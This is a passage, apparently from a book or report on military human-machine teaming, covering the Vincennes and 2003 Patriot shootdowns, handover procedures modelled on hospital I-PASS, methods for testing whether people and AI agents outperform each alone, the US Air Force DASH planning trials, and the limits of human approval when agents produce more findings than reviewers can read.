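On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting small Iranian boats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners shared with military jets. About seven minutes later, two missiles from the ship destroyed the airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The airliner had climbed steadily since take-off, and the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the climb correctly, but the crew believed they were firing at an Iranian F-14 fighter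 that was diving towards them.

Ships sharing a data link identify each aircraft by a track number. According to the timeline in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Vincennes first reported the airliner as 4474, but its crew later knew it as 4131. One crew member recalled that the number changed while the airliner was more than 30 nautical miles away. About two minutes before the missiles hit, another crew member called up 4474 for five seconds, but by then that number belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away.

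The Navy's own history office bases its explanation on this change. According to Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, the computer had adopted the number that a nearby frigate, USS Sides, was using for the airliner, and had given 4474 to a US Navy jet that was descending towards its carrier. When Captain Will Rogers asked what 4474 was doing, meaning the airliner, his crew answered that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the Navy jet that now had that number.

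The official investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, attributed the false reports largely to stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure of what is happening unconsciously distort the evidence to fit. Much of this explanation concerned one crew member, who kept announcing that the aircraft was descending although his own screen would have shown it climbing. The investigation did not accept a mix-up of track numbers as the cause, because it found that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131 and so no "track crossover" had occurred.

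Fogarty's finding does not fully answer Cox's account. Someone could ask about an aircraft by its old track number after that number had moved to another aircraft, even if the two aircraft never shared it at the same time. For *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, Dotterway (1992) compared the recorded data with witnesses' recollections and interviewed Rogers. She supported his argument about the track number and concluded that stress had mattered less than the investigators thought.

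The recorded speeds give this view some support. The airliner was flying at about 385 knots when Vincennes fired, but the ship's report afterwards gave 445 knots, close to the 448 knots at which aircraft 4474 was flying when the crew member called it up. However, the same report gave an altitude of 7,800 feet, which Fogarty traced to the airliner's fall after the missiles hit. The published timeline also omits the captain's question about 4474, although it has many deletions. The track number probably contributed to the confusion, but the evidence does not establish that it decided the outcome.

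Another mistake resembled the one with the Predator's lever. The sailor responsible for identifying aircraft selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, but the device that read identification signals did not automatically follow it. For almost 90 seconds, the device kept reading signals from near the airfield, where it probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The sailor reported a possible F-14, and the airliner kept that label.

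The failures of supervision are clearer. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats passed on the reports that the aircraft was descending, but did not check the display in front of him, which would have shown it climbing. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, issued him a letter of censure for this. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, replied that nobody can double-check every report during a battle, and the defence secretary had the letter withdrawn. Crowe also wanted better displays, because the large screens Rogers used could not show altitude as it changed.

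Some of those involved doubted that the aircraft was an F-14, but few others learned of their doubts. One officer jumped up and told Rogers that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgement. Two crew members on Sides recalled identifying a routine Iran Air flight and telling the ship's tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it. Cox adds that the frigate's commander, David Carlson, judged the aircraft to be civilian but did not transmit his assessment because he assumed that Vincennes had a better picture. Rogers told the admiral in charge of the task force that an F-14 was approaching and that he intended to fire. The admiral, who had no usable live data link to check the report, agreed but told Rogers to warn the aircraft first.

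People still disagree about who was to blame. Fogarty found no negligence by anyone in the US Navy, and Crowe held Iran principally responsible for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight. According to Cox, other naval officers thought Rogers had created the danger by acting too aggressively. The first public version of the investigation left out that his ship had entered Iranian waters. Iran still regards the attack as deliberate.

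A designer can guard against the track-number problem without settling any of this. A system should not reuse an identifier while someone may still be relying on it, and people should identify an object in two ways, such as by number and position. If Rogers had asked about "4474, 20 miles to our north", the crew could have noticed that the number no longer matched the position.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

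Two American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. On 23 March 2003, one hit a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. On 2 April, the other shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

According to the British Ministry of Defence's accident summary (2004), the Patriot's software classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Its criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado's identification equipment did not respond, probably because of a fault. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they lacked a full picture of the surrounding airspace because the battery's own communications equipment had not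 yet arrived from the United States.

This was mainly a failure of supervision. The crew were supervising a largely automatic system and could have declined to fire, and nobody handed over a task in that minute. But to overrule the system, they would have had to make the judgement themselves, with little information from any other source. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not concentrated on recognising false alarms. The British investigators thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited.

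Explanations differ in emphasis. The British investigators blamed the software's criteria, the rules for firing, the training, the missing communications and the Tornado's identification equipment, which sent no signal. A Defense Science Board task force on Patriot (2005) also pointed to poor identification and coordination, and recommended giving operators more involvement and control. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who studied the system for decades, blamed careless automation and training that relied too much on routine drills. If Hawley is right, adding an approval button would have helped little unless crews also knew when to refuse.

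### Why people get worse at taking over

Linda Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined the results of 18 experiments to measure the lumberjack effect, the trade-off described earlier in which automation helps while it works but does harm when it fails. The harm was most likely when automation went beyond analysing information to choosing what to do. This suggests that a headquarters should be more cautious with an agent that recommends a response than with one that sorts reports.

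The National Academies committee connects this result with several other ideas. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that advanced automation leaves people with the hardest cases while taking away the practice they need to handle them. Mica Endsley argued in 2017 that reliability makes the problem worse, because people pay less attention to a system that rarely fails. Units also introduce automation so that people can do other work, so the person who has to take over is likely to be busy.

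Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, is the usual example from civil aviation. In an Air Force paper summarised in Air University's *Human-Machine Teaming and the Human-Technology Interface*, Justin Gates (2025) describes how the autopilot disconnected after a sudden loss of airspeed data. The pilots were poorly prepared to take manual control so abruptly. He recommends realistic practice in manual flying and a standard way of making decisions in an emergency.

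Later research has not settled how far the laboratory results apply to experienced professionals. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning studied licensed nuclear operators in a realistic control-room simulator and did not find the expected trade-off. Onnasch and her colleagues replied that the study had not properly tested the effect. Experienced operators may cope better than the participants in many experiments, but a unit would be unwise to assume that its staff will.

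The National Academies committee observes that a clear display of what an agent is doing helps only once somebody looks at it. The committee also finds that designers still need better ways to draw attention to unusual events and rebuild a person's understanding quickly. Regular manual work is a better-supported remedy for lost skill. But an analyst who practises regularly will not automatically know what an agent was doing before she took over, so she also needs a good handover.

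### What hospitals learned about handovers

The best measurements of a handover method come from children's hospitals. I-PASS is a programme for doctors who pass patients to the next shift, and its name lists what they should cover:

- **Illness severity:** how sick the patient is.
- **Patient summary:** what has happened so far and the current plan.
- **Action list:** what remains to be done, and by when.
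- **Situation awareness and contingency plans:** what might go wrong, and what to do if it does.
- **Synthesis by receiver:** the receiving doctor sums up what she has heard and asks questions.

*Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Amy Starmer and colleagues, *New England Journal of Medicine*, 2014) compared 10,740 admissions at nine hospitals before and after the handover programme began. Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm to patients fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3. Spoken handovers still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

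There was little change in harm that doctors could not have prevented. This is reassuring, because a general improvement in the patients' health would probably have reduced it too. But the study had no comparison group of hospitals without the programme over the same period, so other changes may have contributed. Errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals. The programme also included training, a standard written document, and observers who gave feedback, so the results don't show that a unit could get the same benefit from the five headings alone.

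Applying the method to software agents raises further problems. Two doctors have similar training, so one can say that a patient "looks worse" and expect the other to know roughly what this means. An agent and an analyst share much less background. An intruder, unlike an illness, might also change its behaviour once noticed. The programme improved handovers between people, which is only indirect evidence about handovers between people and machines.

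When the receiver is a language model, its summary is the part of the handover most likely to mislead, because the model can summarize almost anything fluently. Even a correct summary does not show that the model will act on it. A better check is to ask the model what it will do next and what would make it stop, and then have a separate program enforce the most important limits.

### A procedure for handing over

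A unit can combine the hospital method with the lessons of the accidents. Suppose an agent has been following an intruder and reaches the limit of its authority at 02:10. Its message to the analyst should contain seven things:

1. **Urgency:** the intruder may reach the mail server by about 02:25.
2. **Identity:** the affected machine's name, network address and location, so that a mistake in one will show up against the others.
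3. **Situation:** what the intruder has done, the agent's main hypothesis, and links to the original records.
4. **Changes and settings:** the agent has blocked one outside address, and two searches are still running.
5. **Doubts:** a maintenance team may have caused some of the traffic, and nobody has confirmed this.
6. **Next steps:** isolate the machine if the intruder tries to log in to the mail server, but first phone the supply section, which is using it.
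7. **Authority:** what the analyst may do, what the agent may still do, and who is responsible until she accepts.

The most urgent item comes first because she may have time to read only that. The doubts get a separate line because they are easy to lose, as they were on Vincennes. If the agent has no doubts, it should say so, because a blank line could also mean that it failed to check.

The analyst confirms by saying what she intends to do next and what would change her mind. This resembles the back briefing that armies already use, and it reveals more than a reply of "received". If she says, "I'll isolate the machine now," the agent can point out that the supply section has not answered. The system then compares her settings with the agent's, and she accepts the handover. Until she does, the agent remains responsible, within its existing limits.

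The agent also needs a default for when she does not answer. It might keep collecting evidence, call a second person after two minutes, and take only actions that are easy to reverse. The commander should choose this default before the agent goes into use, and anyone who may have to take over should know it by heart, unlike the pilots who did not know where their aircraft would go.

An overlap is better than a switch when the situation is likely to change before the receiver understands it, as in the earlier example, where the intruder moved on at 14:05. It is also better when other people are using the unfinished work, or when someone has started an action that is hard to reverse. During the overlap, the receiver follows the work and asks questions, but only one of the two may act. Otherwise the analyst might restore a connection just after the agent has cut it.

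In a unit with six posts and three shift changes a day, a 15-minute overlap between outgoing and incoming staff at every post takes four and a half hours of staff time daily (6 × 3 × 15 minutes). The unit could limit overlaps to posts with an urgent investigation open. Overlaps between agents take less staff time, so a new agent can run beside the old one for a week with no power to act. Analysts would review the cases where the two agents' outputs differ and learn how the new one tends to behave before they depend on it.

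Rehearsals should include failures, and the people involved should not know exactly when one is coming. An exercise director could:

- freeze an agent halfway through a task and have an analyst finish it;
- cut the data link after the plan has changed but before anyone has updated the agent's standing orders;
- change one setting before a transfer, to see whether the system or the receiver catches it;
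- give an old identifier to a different machine and listen to how people refer to it;
- have a junior analyst raise a correct doubt, and see how far up the chain it gets.

The director should record both how long the receiver takes to describe the situation correctly and whether the team succeeds. In an easy exercise, a team may succeed even if the receiver is slow to understand the situation, but the same delay could cause trouble in a harder one.

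Some rehearsals should contain no attack. After the Vincennes disaster, Fogarty recommended exercises in which some of the approaching drones flew like airliners, so that crews could practise telling them apart from attackers. In *Battle Management Automation*, a 2025 thesis that Air University summarises, Michael Brode argues that operators should train both with and without automation, so that they know when to override it and can work if it fails.

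### Smaller staffs and the people left to take over

All this requires people who can do the work themselves, and some proposals for AI in headquarters would leave fewer of them. The War on the Rocks article, for example, proposes shrinking the part of a headquarters that produces information. A smaller headquarters needs less equipment and gives off fewer radio signals, so it can hide and move more easily. This is a serious advantage when drones and long-range missiles threaten command posts.

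The article's main evidence is the Air Force trial mentioned earlier, held at Nellis Air Force Base in 2025. The software produced courses of action in less than a minute, and 97% were viable, compared with about 19 minutes and 48% for human planners. But the trial was a two-week sprint, and the vendor had cleaned up the data and translated the written material before the software received the problem. One operator called the result an "80 percent solution", and experienced planners still had to find the hidden assumptions that made some options unworkable. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how the software would perform with missing or false data, which is when somebody would most need to take over.

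The article recognises the danger. It recommends keeping the officers with enough experience to challenge the software, and notes that spare people help a headquarters survive the loss of a section chief. It warns that a staff that always plans with machines may be unable to plan without them when the network fails, and that an enemy could exploit officers' trust in the software by feeding the software decoys and false signals.

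Officers learn to challenge an estimate partly by having prepared many of them, including bad ones. If software prepares all the estimates, a headquarters can rely on its senior officers' experience for some years, and a shortage of experienced officers will appear only when they leave. The headquarters could avoid this by having junior officers regularly prepare estimates by hand and compare them with the software's, but that would take some of the time the software saved.

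A smaller staff still has to cover the whole week. A post staffed around the clock needs 168 hours a week, or four people working 42 hours each. If only two of the four could do the job without the software, then for half of the week nobody on duty could take over if it failed. The unit would not notice the problem while the software worked, and its organisation chart would show the post as fully staffed.

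A headquarters should therefore set its minimum size by counting the people who could take over at the worst time, allowing for illness and casualties. It can cut routine production staff fairly freely above that number. The War on the Rocks article proposes a pilot in one headquarters, which would be a good place to try this. The pilot should include days when the software fails without warning, because a comparison made only on days when it works would favour the smallest staff.

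## Testing whether the team does better than its members

A unit that gives its staff new software will probably find that they finish some work sooner. This doesn't establish whether the people improved on what the software would have produced by itself, or how they would cope on a day when it was wrong. To find out, a tester has to run the same kind of work in four arrangements:

1. people alone, with the tools they normally use;
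2. the machine alone, with nobody correcting its output;
3. people and the machine together;
4. people and the machine together, after the tester has made something fail.

Units are most likely to skip testing the machine alone, because nobody intends to let it act without supervision. But a team can do better than its people and still do worse than its machine. Suppose analysts find 80 of 100 planted attacks on their own, an agent finds 90 alone, and the analysts find 86 when they use the agent. Someone who compared only the analysts' two scores would call the agent a success, although the analysts had discarded some of its correct findings. The tester can run the agent alone on recorded or simulated network traffic, where it can't do any damage.

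The four arrangements still don't isolate the effect of interdependence. Two members who never communicate may do better than either alone because each catches some of what the other misses. The tester could add a run in which the same analyst and agent can't see or redirect each other's work, then combine their results by a fixed rule. If the pair does better when the tester restores those abilities, they are probably the reason. In the invented intrusion described earlier, the tester might switch off only the control that lets the analyst change the agent's hypothesis during a search.

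The cases should be equally hard but not identical, since people remember answers. Some participants should start with the agent and others without it, because people improve with practice. Whoever scores the results shouldn't know whether they came from a person or a program. Planted attacks give the tester known answers, which the university study of the Companion lacked. However, if a fifth of the events in the test are attacks, analysts will be more alert than on an ordinary night, when almost none are.

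### What to measure

The tester needs to measure at least outcome, time, recovery from failure and coordination effort. The outcome might be the number of missed attacks or workable plans. The time should run until somebody can act on the result, because a draft that appears in seconds may take many minutes to check. For recovery, the tester should record how long the team takes to notice a failure and to return to its earlier performance, and what it loses in between. Coordination effort includes the time members spend watching, asking, correcting and waiting for one another.

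Damacharla, Javaid and colleagues (2018) reviewed the field in *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)* and found that researchers had no standard set of measures. Several of the measures they collected come from work with robots but also suit software agents. Robot attention demand is the fraction of task time a person spends interacting with the machine. Its inverse, fan-out, is the number of similar machines one person can handle. The analyst in an earlier example, who spent ten minutes of every hour following one agent, had an attention demand of one-sixth and so a fan-out of six.

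Neglect tolerance is roughly how long a machine can work acceptably without attention. But Damacharla and colleagues found that researchers interpret the term in many ways, including as the time the machine stands idle. A tester should settle the definition before using the measure to compare two agents.

Low effort does not always mean the team is working well. An analyst may never intervene because the agent is very good or because she has stopped reading its results, and on a normal day the measurements are the same in either case. The tester can find out which it is by making the agent fail and seeing whether the analyst notices.

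### An invented example with missed attacks

Suppose an agent misses 10% of attacks and an analyst who works separately misses 20%. If both examine everything and the unit responds to an alarm from either, an attack goes undetected only when both miss it. If their errors are independent, this happens in 0.10 × 0.20 = 2% of attacks.

Now suppose that the analyst sees only what the agent flags, and wrongly rejects just 5% of the true alarms. The pair catches 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of attacks, which is worse than the 90% the agent catches alone. The analyst can only remove alarms, so she can't find attacks that the agent missed.

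Units have good reasons to use her as a filter anyway. Suppose the agent raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless events and the analyst on 2%. If either alarm counts, the combined rate is 1 − (0.95 × 0.98) = 6.9%, again assuming independent errors. As a filter, she would remove many of the agent's false alarms, say 80%. For 10,000 events, of which 100 are attacks, the results would be:

| Arrangement | Attacks missed | False alarms | Events the analyst reads |
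|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst alone | 20 | 198 | 10,000 |
| Agent alone | 10 | 495 | 0 |
| Both examine everything, and either alarm counts | 2 | 683 | 10,000 |
| Analyst reviews only what the agent flags | 14.5 | 99 | 585 |

At ten seconds per event, she would need nearly 28 hours to read all 10,000 events, but only about 98 minutes to read the 585 flagged ones. The unit would have to decide whether a missed attack would do more harm than the additional staff and false alarms. A test that reported only accuracy, or only time saved, would not show this trade-off.

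The 2% figure also depends heavily on the analyst's misses being independent of the agent's. The pair's miss rate is the agent's miss rate multiplied by the share of those missed attacks that the analyst also misses. If she misses 60% of them because both struggle with the same unfamiliar methods, the pair misses 6% of all attacks. If she misses all of them, the pair misses 10% and she adds nothing. Reading the agent's verdict first could make her more likely to miss the same attacks. The tester should therefore measure how often she catches the attacks that the agent missed, rather than rely on her overall score.

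The comparison changes again when the agent fails. Suppose an update leaves it unable to recognise a type of attack that makes up 30% of the total. The filter arrangement now misses about 40% of all attacks, because none of that type reaches the analyst. If the analyst and the agent both examine everything, she still catches 80% of that type, and the pair misses only 7.4% of attacks overall. On a normal day, the filter looks slightly worse than the agent alone and saves a great deal of work, so the unit cannot tell how much it is risking unless it also tests with a failure.

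This arithmetic gives the analyst and the agent fixed error rates, so it doesn't require them to work together closely. Working more closely might change those rates. If the analyst can describe a new attack to the agent and have it search for others like it, the agent's miss rate might fall from 10% to 6%. Even with her as a filter, the pair would then miss 10.7% instead of 14.5%. Interdependence would show up in a test as this sort of improvement.

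The test also has to include enough attacks. By the usual calculation, the tester needs about 830 in each arrangement for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between miss rates of 10% and 14.5%. With only 100 in each, the tester would probably see about 10 misses against 14 or 15, a gap that chance could easily produce. The test also needs more than one analyst, because testing one person on 830 attacks would reveal little about her colleagues.

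### What 106 studies found

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) report a meta-analysis, or statistical summary, of 106 studies that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did modestly worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, but clearly better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations.

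A team can do better than people alone and still do worse than the AI alone. In a study of fake hotel reviews, people identified 55% correctly, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's help 69%. Comparing only the first and last figures would hide the fact that the AI did better without people. In a study of bird photographs, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. The usual explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when to ignore the AI. The averages fit this explanation, since combinations tended to gain when people were better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better.

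The type of work also mattered. Combinations tended to lose performance on decisions, such as classifying an image, and did better when creating something, such as a text. Only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks, so that finding is less secure. It is still relevant to a headquarters, where staff both draft plans and choose between them. Tong's review describes the same pattern for judgements as "negative synergy".

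This is good evidence against assuming that a person's approval makes a machine's output better, but much weaker evidence about joint activity. In nearly all the systems, the AI gave an answer and a person then made the final decision, which is closer to the filter than to an investigation in which each side redirects the other. The studies also date from 2020 to 2023, so few tested anything like a current language model. Better models may make the losses larger, because the AI will more often be better than the person at the task, and people will have less to add by overruling it.

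### A synthetic pilot in a drone crew

In *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (2018), Nathan McNeese, Mustafa Demir, Nancy Cooke and Christopher Myers studied a job that nobody could do alone. Three-member crews flew a simulated drone and photographed targets on the ground. The navigator planned the route and told the pilot about restrictions on it, the pilot controlled speed and altitude, and the photographer adjusted the camera. The pilot and photographer had to agree on a speed and altitude that suited the picture, and the pilot needed to know when the picture was good enough to move on. The crew members communicated by text message.

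The researchers compared three types of crew, with ten crews of each type. The pilot was either a computer program built on a model of human thinking, an inexperienced person, or an experimenter who knew the task well and coordinated with the others. Crews with the program did about as well over a whole mission as those with the novice, but they dealt with individual targets less efficiently. Crews with the expert did best on the other measures.

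Demir, McNeese and Cooke (2017) studied how such crews shared information. Teammates often send each other information before being asked, and crews that did this more tended to perform better. Crews with the synthetic pilot did it less. This is a measured example of the soft interdependence described earlier. Evaluators who recorded only the mission score would have rated the program equal to a novice and missed this weakness.

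These results bear on interdependence, because the type of pilot changed how the whole crew worked. But they don't fully separate interdependence from skill, since the expert both knew the task better and coordinated better, and either could explain the crew's advantage. With ten crews of each type, the experiment could also have missed a moderate difference in mission scores. A program from before language models also had much more trouble with ordinary text messages than a current agent would.

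In later experiments, a hidden experimenter played the synthetic pilot, and the researchers deliberately made displays fail, had the pilot behave strangely, or had a simulated cyber attack take control of it. The crew had limited time to overcome each problem. This is the fourth arrangement in the list above, and few tests of military software include it. A hidden person can also stand in for an agent that doesn't exist yet, though a person pretending to fail may not fail the way software does.

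### Cyber defence games

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, led by Cleotilde Gonzalez, have built games in which people and programs defend a simulated computer network. Their programs use instance-based learning, choosing actions based on how similar choices turned out before. In *Turing-like Experiment in a Cyber Defense Game* (2024), such a program and human defenders separately played the same scenario against two attack programs. The program's decisions were similar to the people's.

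This is useful if a program is meant to stand in for a human defender, but it compares two individuals rather than testing a team. Similar decisions could even be a disadvantage in a partner because, as the missed-attack example showed, a second defender with the same weaknesses adds little.

A newer experiment put the program on a team with people (Yinuo Du, Baptiste Prébot and colleagues, 2025, *Experimental evaluation of cognitive agents for collaboration in human-autonomy cyber defense teams*). People played with a partner that learned from experience in the way just described, one that followed fixed rules of thumb, or one that acted at random. Teams with the learning partner did best, and those with the random partner did worst.

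On the measures of teamwork, the learning partner adapted better to how each person played, but it was less consistent and harder to predict than the one that followed rules. Interdependence analysis asks designers to provide for both adaptability and predictability, which conflicted in this study. The two competent partners also reduced people's effort, which the researchers thought might lead to over-reliance.

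The advantage of a sensible partner over a random one mostly shows that tool quality matters. The difference between the learning and rule-following partners is better evidence about interdependence, but those two also differed in skill. Comparing the three partners also doesn't establish whether a person would have done better alone. For a unit choosing an agent, the most useful result is that the best-scoring partner was not the most predictable. The unit might accept less predictability in an agent that tags traffic but not in one that can disconnect a server.

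*Evaluation of an Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, by Blakely, Billings and colleagues, describes a trial that came closer to real operations, held at NATO's 2022 Cyber Coalition exercise in Tallinn. Six teams had to meet a list of objectives, including monitoring a simulated power grid, and stop the other teams from doing the same. Three teams, chosen at random, had a prototype defence agent. The evaluation included the participants' own reports.

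Random assignment is better than letting the keenest teams volunteer for the agent. But there were only three teams on each side, so one unusually good team could have decided the comparison. The design measures how access to an agent affects a team, but it can't show whether the agent would have done as well alone or which connections between agent and team mattered. Most research on human-machine teams has the opposite weakness. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) reports that a review of 76 studies found that most took place in laboratories and had limited relevance to real operations.

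### The US Air Force's planning trials

The best-known military data come from the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In this series of experiments in Las Vegas, companies and a team of military programmers spend about two weeks building software for one part of battle management, and military crews try it. The published results are mostly about the software, despite the reference to teaming in the name.

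In the following table, "software" means what the programs produced by themselves, and MASH is a follow-on trial that combined several programs.

| Trial | Crews alone | Software | Crews with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, spring 2025 | Baseline | Errors about as common as people's | Decisions seven times faster |
| DASH 2, summer 2025 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | No figure published |
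| DASH 3, autumn 2025 | About 19 minutes, 48% of plans viable | Under a minute, 97% viable for the best program | No figure published |
| MASH, May 2026 | One task in 50 to 60 minutes | No figure published | Five or six tasks in that time, by one captain's account |

DASH 1 provides the clearest measurement of people and software together. According to an official release, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), crews first worked through a scenario with their existing tools. They then faced similar but not identical scenarios with new software that helped them decide which actions against a target or other object were possible, permitted and desirable. With the software, average decision time fell to about a seventh of what it had been with the existing tools.

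Every crew worked without the software first, so practice may explain some of the difference, but the difference is probably too large for practice to explain all of it. The colonel leading the project also reported that the software alone responded to more than twice as many problems as people alone. He gave no accuracy figure for the two together. The software therefore seems to have helped the crews decide faster, but the trial doesn't show whether crews using it did better than the software alone.

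In DASH 2, the programs had to choose the best available weapon for a target. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) describes a comparison between people alone and people with software, but its main figures are for the software's output. Two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes to read those for one problem.

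According to the official account, the software is as accurate as people. Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team that runs the trials, was more guarded in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), saying that not all of the machine's plans would work and that the mistakes were subtle. His example in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* was a program that might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without considering that the sky was cloudy. An officer who knows the weapon could catch this quickly, but a tired or less experienced one might not. A plausible plan with one such mistake may take longer to check than an obviously bad one.

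DASH 3 produced the figures that the War on the Rocks article uses to argue for smaller headquarters. The programs had to build complete courses of action, including supporting aircraft, fuel, timing and risk. Henley's official release, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, calls the machines "up to 90% faster", but a drop from 19 minutes to less than one would be a cut of about 95% or more. The figures may come from different comparisons.

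In this experiment, the Air Force compared a tool with people, not a team with its members. It also compared the 97% achieved by the best of several tools with the typical human result. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) reports further limits that Colonel John Ohlund, the project's director, explained afterwards. Only the company behind the 97% figure is known to have prepared the data as thoroughly as described earlier, and none of the six companies' tools was ready for planning staffs to use.

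The people worked under handicaps. Most had trained for air operations, but the problems also involved space, cyber and ships. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The organisers deliberately put them under time pressure. Because the trial was unclassified, nobody could use the networks and performance data they knew. People and programs received the same documents beforehand, about 20 pages in all, but the people often forgot or misremembered the details.

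A better search function might have fixed some of those memory problems without writing any plans. A fair test would include people with such a tool, since otherwise some of the benefit credited to planning may come from looking things up. Neither the release nor Breaking Defense reports whether the evaluators knew which plans came from software. Weather had caused trouble for the programs in DASH 2, but it entered this trial only when organisers announced an effect such as a closed airfield.

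Despite these limits, the result has some value. Real staffs face unfamiliar problems under pressure, and a program that copes well with them could be valuable. The difference between 97% and 48% is also too large to attribute only to the people performing below their usual level. But even at 97%, someone still has to check the plans. If a commander receives ten plans and their errors are independent, there is about a 26% chance that at least one won't work (1 − 0.97¹⁰).

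The time saved also depends on this checking. Suppose a program takes one minute and an officer then spends 12 minutes checking and repairing its plan. The team would take 13 minutes instead of 19, a saving of about a third. It might also produce a better plan than either alone, or the officer might damage a good one, as people did with the hotel reviews. No published figure from DASH 3 would settle this.

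Creating courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for developing a plan it can carry out. If software handled all 13 steps and got each one right 97% of the time, and nobody caught its errors, only about 67% of plans would be error-free (0.97¹³). Testing the parts separately would not reveal this, so the Air Force was right to test several steps together next.

In MASH, held in May 2026, different companies' programs identified possible actions against a target, matched weapons or other capabilities to them, and built the courses of action. Henley's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* describes how each program passed its results to the next through software from the Air Force's research laboratory. MASH mainly tested whether programs can hand work to one another, with people judging the output. The operators affected the tools by giving feedback to the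 developers sitting behind them, who then changed the code.

The evidence that MASH crews worked faster is one captain's comparison of his team's performance with its performance a week earlier, but the team had also had a week's practice in between. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis of the data was continuing and that early trends also pointed to faster decisions (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026).

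The latest DASH trial came closer to testing a team. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that a crew led by a member of the Space Force worked through baseline runs and then runs with the companies' software. The scenarios included mid-run changes to the rules of engagement, which could force people and software to revise a plan together. A separate program recorded how the crew carried out the process in each run. The release includes praise for the results but no figures.

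With those records, the Air Force could carry out much of a fair test at little extra cost. It could score the software's first plan and the crew's final one by the same standard, and count how often the crew corrected the software's mistakes or introduced new ones. In some runs, it could also withhold a rule change from the software without telling the crew, and measure how long they took to notice.

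## Overseeing joint work and assigning responsibility

A test can show a commander how a team performs under conditions the tester chose, but once the team is at work, somebody has to oversee it and answer for what it does. Armed forces often promise to keep a human in the loop to approve what the machine produces. This approval is itself a handover, because the machine finishes its part, passes the result to a person and waits for an answer.

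### What an approval secures

When someone entitled to decide approves an action, they give it authority and may also catch a mistake. They can authorise it without reading the result, but to catch mistakes they need time, information, and some basis for judgement other than what the machine provides.

An approval usually meets the first two of the four conditions for a clean handover, because the agent has a finished result and can write it down. It often fails the third. In the earlier timing example, the analyst needed longer to understand the situation than the intruder took to move on. If the agent had asked her to approve a plan, she could have answered in time only by accepting or rejecting it unread. Rejecting it would also have been unsafe, because the intruder would still have controlled the server.

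Approval works differently when the approver has helped produce the result. Suppose an analyst suspects that someone has stolen a contractor's password, so she has an agent look for evidence. The agent recommends closing the contractor's account. She has followed the search, so she understands the recommendation at once. But the agent searched where she told it to, so its conclusion supports her suspicion less than it seems to, and she is partly approving her own idea.

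A colleague who took no part in the search would be more independent but would need time to catch up. For a decision that is hard to reverse, the unit could have this colleague check a few of the original records and ask what else might explain them. If someone can reopen the account in a minute, the analyst's approval is probably enough.

Concentrating on the final approval also draws attention away from earlier stages such as preparing the data, as Bode (2025) points out in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*. She warns that the person in the loop may be "ornamental rather than meaningful". In the contractor's case, the decisive choice might have been made months earlier, when someone decided not to keep login records for part of the network, and a person who read only the agent's recommendation would not find that out.

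### More findings than people can read

Suppose a unit runs 20 agents that each produce 30 findings an hour, and a person needs two minutes to check each finding. Checking an hour's 600 findings takes 1,200 minutes, so the unit needs 20 people who do nothing else and never take a break. Filling those 20 posts around the clock, at four people per post, would take 80 people.

If only three reviewers are on duty, they can properly check 90 of the 600 findings that arrive each hour. They could approve all 600 by spending 18 seconds on each, but the records would show a human approval for every action, and a supervisor who saw only the records could not distinguish this from careful review. If the reviewers instead checked 90 properly and made the others wait, the backlog would grow by 510 an hour. If the unit let the other 510 take effect unread, there would be no human in the loop for 85% of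 its findings.

Checking a random 15% of findings offers little protection against individual mistakes. If 1% of findings contain a serious mistake, the agents make six an hour, and the reviewers will see about one of them. But the sample is useful for measuring how well the agents work. In an eight-hour shift, the reviewers read 720 findings and should see about seven serious mistakes. If a software update raised the error rate to 3%, they would see about 22, an increase that is unlikely to be chance. They could then stop the agents before the next shift, though most of that day's mistakes would already have got through.

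The agents could mark the findings they are least sure about so that reviewers read those first. Reviewers should still check some findings at random, because the agents would not mark wrong findings that they were confident about.

### When people defer to the machine

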